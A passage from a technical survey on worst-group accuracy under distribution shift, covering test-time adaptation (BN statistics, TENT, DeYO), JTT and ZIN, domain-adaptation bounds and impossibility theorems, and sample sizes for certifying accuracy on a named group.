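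They also tested the method on Rotated MNIST without given groups, by training another network to sort the images into 12 clusters. In the version of the paper with this experiment, ARM-CML had a worst-group accuracy of 81.7% with the learned groups, compared with 74.3% for ERM and 88.7% for ARM-CML with the true angles. The learned groups therefore gave about half the improvement over ERM that the true angles gave. Rotation is an easy case because it is the main way images of the same digit differ.

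In use, each batch has to come from one group. The inputs don't have to arrive together, because the network can update its statistics one input at a time. If $\bar{a}$ and $\overline{a^2}$ are the averages of a channel's activations and squared activations on a new input, and $t$ inputs came before it, then

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{t\mu + \bar{a}}{t+1}, \qquad s \leftarrow \frac{t s + \overline{a^2}}{t+1}, \qquad \sigma^2 = s - \mu^2.$$

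On TinyImageNet-C, this brought ARM-BN close to its full accuracy within 50 images, although it had trained with batches of 100. But the stream must still come from one group. If characters from two writers alternate, the averages fit neither writer, just as one set of statistics does not fit images with different corruptions.

ARM also assumes that the distribution of a group's inputs indicates how to label them. For example, a writer's other characters show whether a looped shape is a "2" or an "a". If two writers produced identical pages but meant different things by the same shape, the network could not distinguish them from unlabelled batches.

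These conditions make the usual groups in Waterbirds unsuitable. Each of the four groups contains only one kind of bird, so all the images in a group-wise batch would have the same label. Zhang and colleagues point out that an adaptive network could learn to recognise the group and give every image that group's label. It would do very well on test batches sorted the same way, but a developer would need to know the labels to sort them.

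### Why new statistics leave the background in place

BN adaptation can run on Waterbirds without group labels, but it does not change the weights that depend on the background. Suppose a channel's value is 0 for a land background and 1 for water. In training, 26% of the images have water backgrounds, so the stored mean is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Half of the test images have water backgrounds, so re-estimation changes both values to 0.5.

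| Background | Output with stored statistics | Output with new statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Land | −0.59 | −1.00 |
| Water | 1.69 | 1.00 |

The difference between land and water shrinks by only 12%, and the next layer uses it as before. Every land image also moves further towards "land". This would make waterbirds on land, usually the worst group, harder to classify correctly and landbirds on water easier.

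A channel may instead combine the two cues. Let $u$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let $v$ be 1 for water and −1 for land, and let the activation be $u + 2v$. A waterbird on land has an activation of −1, and a landbird on water has an activation of 1. Re-estimation shifts and rescales both in the same way, so the landbird's activation stays higher than the waterbird's, and no threshold can classify both correctly.

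The exception is a batch in which every image has the same background, because the background channel is then constant and subtracting the mean removes it. But someone would have to sort the test images by background first, and the network would use the background again in the next mixed batch.

### Test-time adaptation with spurious correlations

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) measures how several methods affect the worst group when a network adapts to data with a spurious correlation, using Waterbirds and a two-class version of Colored MNIST. EATA, like SAR, minimises entropy only on images with fairly confident predictions. DeYO is the paper's own method. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

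| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Colored MNIST, average | Colored MNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 20.1 |
| TENT | 83.0 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 52.4 | 60.8 | 18.0 |
| SAR | 82.6 | 53.4 | 58.4 | 12.4 |
| DeYO | 87.4 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 67.4 |

On Waterbirds, TENT barely changes average accuracy but lowers worst-group accuracy by nearly 11 points, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss the harm. SENTRY, another method in the comparison, raises average accuracy by 2.6 points but lowers worst-group accuracy by 4.0.

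The comparison does not include BN adaptation alone. TENT's loss could therefore come from the new statistics, from entropy minimisation or from both.

#### Confident mistakes

Entropy minimisation can increase a network's reliance on the background. For two classes, let $a$ be the network's score and $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ the probability of "waterbird". The slope of the entropy with respect to the score is

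$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,p(1-p),$$

so lowering the entropy pushes each score further in the direction it already points, whether or not the prediction is right.

The earlier score $a = u + 2v$ has a weight of 1 on the bird and 2 on the background. A waterbird on land has a score of −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. An entropy step on this image lowers the bird's weight and raises the background's, each by an amount proportional to 0.20. Images where bird and background agree have scores of 3 or −3, and a step on them raises both weights by an amount proportional to 0.14. If each kind makes up half the test images, the bird's weight falls overall and the background's rises. TENT can make this change through $\gamma$, which scales each channel separately.

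The paper proves a related result for linear classifiers. An entropy step on an input $x$ with predicted label $\hat{y}$, which is 1 or −1, narrows the gap between the two classes' average scores if

$$\hat{y}\,x \cdot (m_+ - m_-) < 0,$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average inputs of the two classes in the test data. For the waterbird on land, the left side is −2.

Choosing only confident predictions does not avoid the problem. In the worst group of Waterbirds, accuracy was lowest in the lowest quarter of the entropy range, where the network was most confident. Heatmaps showed that the network focused on the bird in confident correct predictions and more on the background in confident wrong ones.

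#### Checking for shape

DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", cuts each image into patches and shuffles them. This destroys the object's shape but preserves much of the colour and texture. It then measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

$$\text{PLPD}(x) = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the shuffled image. If the probability of "landbird" only drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the prediction probably did not depend on the bird's shape, and DeYO leaves the image out. It trains only on images with low entropy and a large drop, and gives more weight to those with the largest drops. This takes one extra pass through the network per image.

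DeYO raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on Waterbirds and 47 on Colored MNIST. It needs no group labels during adaptation, but it assumes that shape is the reliable cue. This assumption suits birds and digits. In CelebA, however, the class is hair colour, which shuffling largely preserves, while the facial features that distinguish men from women depend more on shape. DeYO might therefore favour the wrong images.

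Few studies of test-time adaptation appear to have measured worst-group accuracy so far, and most report averages over corruptions. But *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) measures both average and worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. Its method, DualTTA, exceeds DeYO's average accuracy by 4.54 points on Colored MNIST and 1.37 points on Waterbirds. The worst group's accuracy cannot be inferred from these averages, as TENT and SENTRY illustrate.

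Adaptation also still performs worse than training-time methods. DeYO's 73.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds is well below the 86.7% and 91.4% that Liu and colleagues reported for JTT and group DRO. The starting networks differ, and DeYO could be applied to a network already trained with JTT or group DRO, so the gap does not show how well the two approaches could work together.

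## What a guarantee would require

Unlabelled test images cannot confirm DeYO's assumption that shape is the reliable cue. The other methods also depend on assumptions about the shift. The table lists these assumptions, what researchers have proved, and which guarantee is missing. A dash means the evidence comes from experiments.

| Method | Information it needs | Assumption about the shift | Proved | Missing guarantee |
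|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for training and validation | Known groups occur in new proportions | Convergence when the loss is convex | Generalisation for deep networks |
| CVaR DRO | A minimum group size | No important group is smaller than this | A bound on each such group's training loss | Generalisation to new examples |
| JTT | Class labels for training, group labels for validation | The first model's errors indicate which groups need weight | – | Generalisation; low error on unlabelled groups |
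| DFR | A held-out set with group labels | Known groups occur in new proportions, and the network has learned the core features | Results for simplified linear models | Generalisation with real features |
| BN adaptation | Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution | Every input's activations shift and rescale in the same way | Reversal of such a change | Low error under other changes |
| TENT | Unlabelled inputs with well-mixed classes | Confident predictions are usually correct | – | Low error on the new distribution |
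| ARM | Group labels for training, single-group batches in use | New groups resemble the training groups | – | Low error on a new group |

Only BN adaptation has a result that applies directly to a new distribution, and that result holds only for a very specific kind of shift. JTT's assumption is harder to check because it can be true or false for the same training data.

### Two explanations for the same errors

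Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two binary features and a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The features are the shape and colour of a digit. Shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%:

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

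Two different processes produce these percentages:

- Shape is the stable feature and matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Colour is spurious, matching the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- Colour is the stable feature and matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. Shape is spurious, matching the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

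If nobody records which half an image came from, the two datasets have the same distribution. Collecting more images would not distinguish them.

Suppose JTT's first model makes the best predictions that these features allow. It predicts from colour and misclassifies 15% of the images. In three-quarters of these errors, shape matches the label. JTT then upweights the errors by a factor of 6. Among images where shape and colour disagree, those whose label matches shape now have a total weight of $6 \times 11.25 = 67.5$, compared with 21.25 for those whose label matches colour. The second model therefore predicts from shape. Any factor between about 1.9 and 17 has this effect.

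The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by the label and the spurious feature.

| Stable feature | First model (follows colour) | Second model (follows shape) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 0% |

Upweighting misclassified examples helps if shape is the stable feature, because the errors are then images with misleading colours. If colour is stable, the errors are label noise, and upweighting them makes the second model rely on a spurious feature that the first model had ignored.

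Validation group labels resolve the ambiguity because the person who defines the groups supplies the information about which feature is spurious. Tuning for worst-group accuracy would select the factor of 6 if the groups were defined by colour, and 1 if they were defined by shape.

Lin and colleagues built both versions as image datasets and tested several methods on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL uses a first model's errors to split the training data into environments, which are parts of the data with different distributions. IRM searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In this experiment, it used the true environments. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

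| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL shows the reversal that the arithmetic predicts. LfF's gains and losses relative to ERM are much smaller. The experiment did not include JTT.

### Learning stable features without group labels

Lin and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. They define the stable features as the direct causes of the label. For any mixture of environments with spurious features, another process can generate the same distribution of inputs and labels while making at least one of those spurious features stable. No algorithm can therefore identify the stable features from inputs and labels without an additional assumption, such as that the first model relies mainly on the spurious features.

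Their method, ZIN, instead uses extra information $Z$ about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns the examples to $K$ environments. ZIN then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\omega}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + c\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ selects the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all the environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$. $R$ is the loss on all the data, $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a separate classifier does better in some environment, the relation between the selected features and the label must vary, and the penalty is positive. ZIN searches for the split that makes this penalty largest.

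Let $H(Y \mid A)$ be the lowest expected loss when predicting the label from $A$. The theorem has two main conditions:

1. Once the stable features $X_v$ are known, the environments add no information about the label: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every possible $\rho$.
2. For every spurious feature $X_s$, some split exposes its instability: $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for some $\rho$ and some $C > 0$.

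With a suitable $c$, ZIN then selects exactly the stable features. The proof also assumes that the classifiers are flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding features cannot cancel the penalty for a spurious one. Under similar assumptions, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN.

These conditions also show when errors can serve as group labels. In the two-feature example, let $Z$ record whether the first model misclassified an image. This split satisfies both conditions if shape is stable, but violates the first if colour is stable, because an image's colour and the model's error together determine its label.

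The choice of $Z$ made a large difference in Lin and colleagues' experiments. On a CelebA task where gender was spuriously correlated with smiling, ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN also scored 47.6% when $Z$ was a single facial attribute, but it reached 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. When ZIN classified land cover in Africa after training elsewhere, its accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate data. Climate helps to predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition.

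The theorem covers feature selection, with an extension to linear combinations of features. It does not cover deep networks that learn their own features.

### A bound on error under a new distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that does not require knowing which features are stable. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of binary classifiers, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and target distributions. For every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

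$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ can be estimated from labelled source data. The second term measures how differently the two distributions look to classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\right|.$$

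This is the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers, in how often the two disagree. Disagreement doesn't depend on the true labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate this change, although finding the exact maximum is usually computationally infeasible.

The last term is the joint error,

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\left[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\right],$$

the smallest total error that any one classifier achieves on the two distributions. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both.

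The proof uses the classifier $h^*$ that achieves this minimum. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on the target. Their disagreement rate on the source differs from this rate by at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, and is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

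The two-feature example shows why computing $\lambda$ requires target labels. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains the classifiers that follow shape, follow colour, or predict the opposite of either. Shape and colour disagree in 32.5% of the training images but in 70% of the new ones. The 70% could arise if shape is stable and colour matches the label 10% of the time, or if colour is stable and shape matches the label about 21% of the time. The table gives the terms of the bound for the classifier that follows colour.

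| Stable feature | Source error | Half the divergence | Joint error $\lambda$ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 1.025 | 0.90 |
| Colour | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.825 | 0.15 |

Both rows have the same labelled training data and unlabelled new data, so the first two terms are also the same. Telling whether $\lambda$ is 0.50 or 0.30 would require target labels. The bound is also too loose to be useful in either case.

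Estimating the divergence from samples makes the bound looser still. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each distribution, it gains the term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $D$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For a linear classifier on about 2,000 fixed features, $D$ is about 2,000. With 50,000 images from each distribution, this term alone is about 3.8, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 120 million images from each.

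Burns and Steinhardt argue that a more flexible class does not solve the problem. If some network in the class classifies both distributions perfectly, then $\lambda = 0$, and the inequality behind the bound reduces to

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \left|\varepsilon_T(h) - \varepsilon_S(h)\right|,$$

which is true of any two numbers. They conclude that the bound is uninformative even with the divergence in place of the last term. That goes slightly too far, because a small measured divergence would still limit the target error. But a class flexible enough to make $\lambda$ zero can probably also find large differences between clean and corrupted images, which makes the divergence large.

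The bound also does not justify matching feature distributions for its own sake, because matching can raise $\lambda$. This happened in the label-shift example, where the new statistics moved the two classes relative to the old threshold.

### Impossibility theorems

A better algorithm might be able to do without a small divergence or a small joint error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that covariate shift is not enough to replace either of them. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They show that neither of these pairs of assumptions guarantees success:

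- covariate shift and a small joint error;
- covariate shift and a small divergence.

In each case, they construct distributions for which every algorithm, with any number of examples, has at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more under some labelling that meets the assumptions.

In a simple example of the second case, points lie at equal small intervals along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. Because the points alternate, classifiers that split the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two distributions. Covariate shift also holds, since no point occurs in both. But the target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner would receive the same data either way.

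Under covariate shift, each exact input has the same label probabilities in both datasets. The same photograph rarely appears in both, so transferring labels between different photographs requires a further assumption about which ones are similar.

The same paper gives another pair of examples, about importance weighting. The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The learner must choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it.

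Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, with a source error of 10%. Reweighting the source data to match the target uses only points above 0.9, which are labelled 1, so the threshold moves to 1. This lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are also 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0. The training data are identical in both cases, but the covariate-shift assumption fails in the second.

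The theorems are worst-case results, so they do not imply that adaptation usually fails. They also do not rule out a guarantee under stronger assumptions, and it is enough for the divergence and the joint error both to be small. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under covariate shift and very strong further assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some of these settings, however, most of the examples can be unlabelled target data, which provably reduces the number of labels needed.

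### Accurate statistics without accurate predictions

The theory behind BN adaptation includes a bound that readers could mistake for a guarantee of accuracy. Proposition 1 of Schneider and colleagues concerns a channel whose stored mean and variance are $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ and whose true values on the new data are $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$. The layer mixes the stored statistics, which count as $N$ pseudo-samples, with estimates from $n$ new samples. The proposition bounds the expected squared distance between the mixed and true statistics, where this distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The lower bound is

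$$L = \left(\sigma_t - \sqrt{\tfrac{N}{N+n}\sigma_s^2 + \tfrac{n-1}{N+n}\sigma_t^2}\right)^2 + \frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{(N+n)^2} + \frac{n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}.$$

The first term is the mismatch in standard deviations. The second comes from keeping part of the old mean, and the third from estimating the new mean on a finite sample. The upper bound adds a term for the uncertainty in the estimated variance.

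In the sensor example with $N = 0$, $L$ falls from 0.079 with 8 images to 0.006 with 100. With 8 images and $N = 16$, $L$ is 0.34, mostly because the layer keeps two-thirds of the old mean. The formula therefore helps to choose $N$, which is how Schneider and colleagues use it.

The bounds contain no labels, classifier or error rate. They are the same for the label-shift and sensor examples, because the old and new statistics are the same in both. Yet bringing the distance to zero restores accuracy in the sensor example and sharply lowers it in the label-shift example. Schneider and colleagues' evidence that better statistics improve accuracy comes from experiments.

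A theorem by Burns and Steinhardt comes closer to a guarantee of accuracy by restricting the shift. Suppose each activation $x$ changes to $ax + b + e$, where $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants and the deviation $e$ averages zero, never exceeds $r$ in size and is uncorrelated with $x$. Take the stored mean as 0 and the stored standard deviation as $\sigma$, and let $\eta = r/(a\sigma)$ be less than 1. After matching the exact mean and variance, the corrected activation $\hat{x}$ satisfies

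$$|\hat{x} - x| \le 2|x|\,\eta + \frac{r}{a}(1 + 2\eta).$$

In the sensor example, $a = 0.70$ and $\sigma = 1.12$. If the deviations are at most 0.07, the correction can change only predictions whose original activation was within about 0.14 of the threshold. Accuracy is then at least 95.7%, compared with 97.7% before the sensor changed. This accuracy guarantee covers only one channel and assumes that $r$ is known. A developer cannot determine $r$ from the new sensor's unlabelled images alone, but could estimate it by recording the same scenes with both sensors.

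### Certifying error on a named group

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by labelling a random sample of the group in question, drawn from the distribution where the model will be used. The only requirement is that the sample was not used to train or choose the model.

One-tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, which was enough to tune JTT, contains about 13 waterbirds on land. Suppose a model classifies 11 of them correctly, an accuracy of 85%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 55% to 98%. The lower end is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 11 or more right, and the upper end is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 11 or fewer right. Larger samples narrow the interval:

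| Images from the group | Correct | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11 | 55% to 98% |
| 133 | 113 | 78% to 91% |
| 642 | 546 | 82% to 88% |

To establish with 95% confidence that a model is at least 90% accurate on waterbirds on land, a developer needs at least 29 images from that group, all classified correctly. If the group were as rare as in the Waterbirds training data, finding 29 would mean labelling about 2,500 images. The result would apply only to that group, under the conditions in which the images were taken.

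Using the same images to choose the model's settings weakens the claim, because the search favours models that did well by luck. A model with a true accuracy of 60% has a 6% chance of getting 11 or more of the 13 images right. Among 50 such models with independent errors, there is a 95% chance that at least one does so. Real candidates make similar mistakes to one another, so the effect is usually smaller, but the ordinary confidence interval no longer has its stated coverage.

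One correction is to divide the 5% chance of error among the 50 candidates, so that the intervals are valid for all of them at once. For 11 correct out of 13, the interval then runs from about 36% to 99.7%. It is usually better to choose the model on one labelled sample and measure its accuracy on another.

### Recent results with stated assumptions

Some recent theory gives guarantees for simpler versions of these methods. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies last-layer retraining with more examples than features. In that setting, the last layer usually cannot fit every example, so the example weights keep their effect.

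Their data have two known classes with normally distributed features, and the last layer minimises squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rare and common classes, and let $\kappa$ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. As both numbers grow, the weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\kappa}{2\pi_+ - \kappa}, \qquad \text{provided that } \kappa < 2\pi_+.$$

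The first term is the usual weight. The second is a correction for having a limited number of examples per feature. With a rare class of 20% and $\kappa = 0.2$, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected one is 7. If each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, their equations give these error rates:

| Method | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
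| Usual weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Corrected weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Deleting common examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the usual weight. Deleting examples worked better than weighting them in the earlier comparison, but it works worse here because the weights still work and deletion leaves less data for estimating the last layer.

The proof that the corrected weight minimises the worst-class error also assumes that a higher weight always lowers the rare class's error. This held in Stromberg and colleagues' simulations but can fail. At $\kappa = 0.3$, solving the same equations gives an error of 8.4% with the corrected weight of 13 and 7.9% with the usual weight of 4.

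The theorem does not cover DFR on Waterbirds, because DFR fits about 2,000 features to 532 images. In their own image experiments, Stromberg and colleagues replace the number of features with an estimate of the data's effective dimension. Smaller samples of CelebA needed a larger weight, as the theory predicts.

Lai and Muthukumar's bounds on each group's error require normally distributed features and a sufficiently strong core feature. For normally distributed data, Park and colleagues show that worst-group error rises as a classifier aligns with the spurious direction and falls as it aligns with the core direction. They assume a correlation so extreme that some groups are missing from the training data, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The proof for AQR, a test-time adaptation method, covers only a simplified case.

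Experiments can also show when a method works. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the held-out data are imbalanced. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of each class bunch together on the training data but not on held-out data, but their tests on four datasets did not support this. Retraining gave no improvement over ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but large gains when the held-out set was better balanced. They conclude that AFR, which upweights poorly predicted examples, works mainly by implicitly balancing the groups. AFR therefore depends on the same link between errors and groups as JTT.

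Conditional results are still useful because developers can check or arrange some of the conditions. Lin and colleagues' theorem is a reason to record the time and place of each photograph and to avoid information that directly causes or results from the label. Developers can use the formula for class weights to check whether a rare class has enough examples for weighting to equalise the errors. With 2,000 features and a rare class that makes up 5% of the data, the last layer needs more than 20,000 examples, about 1,000 of them from the rare class.
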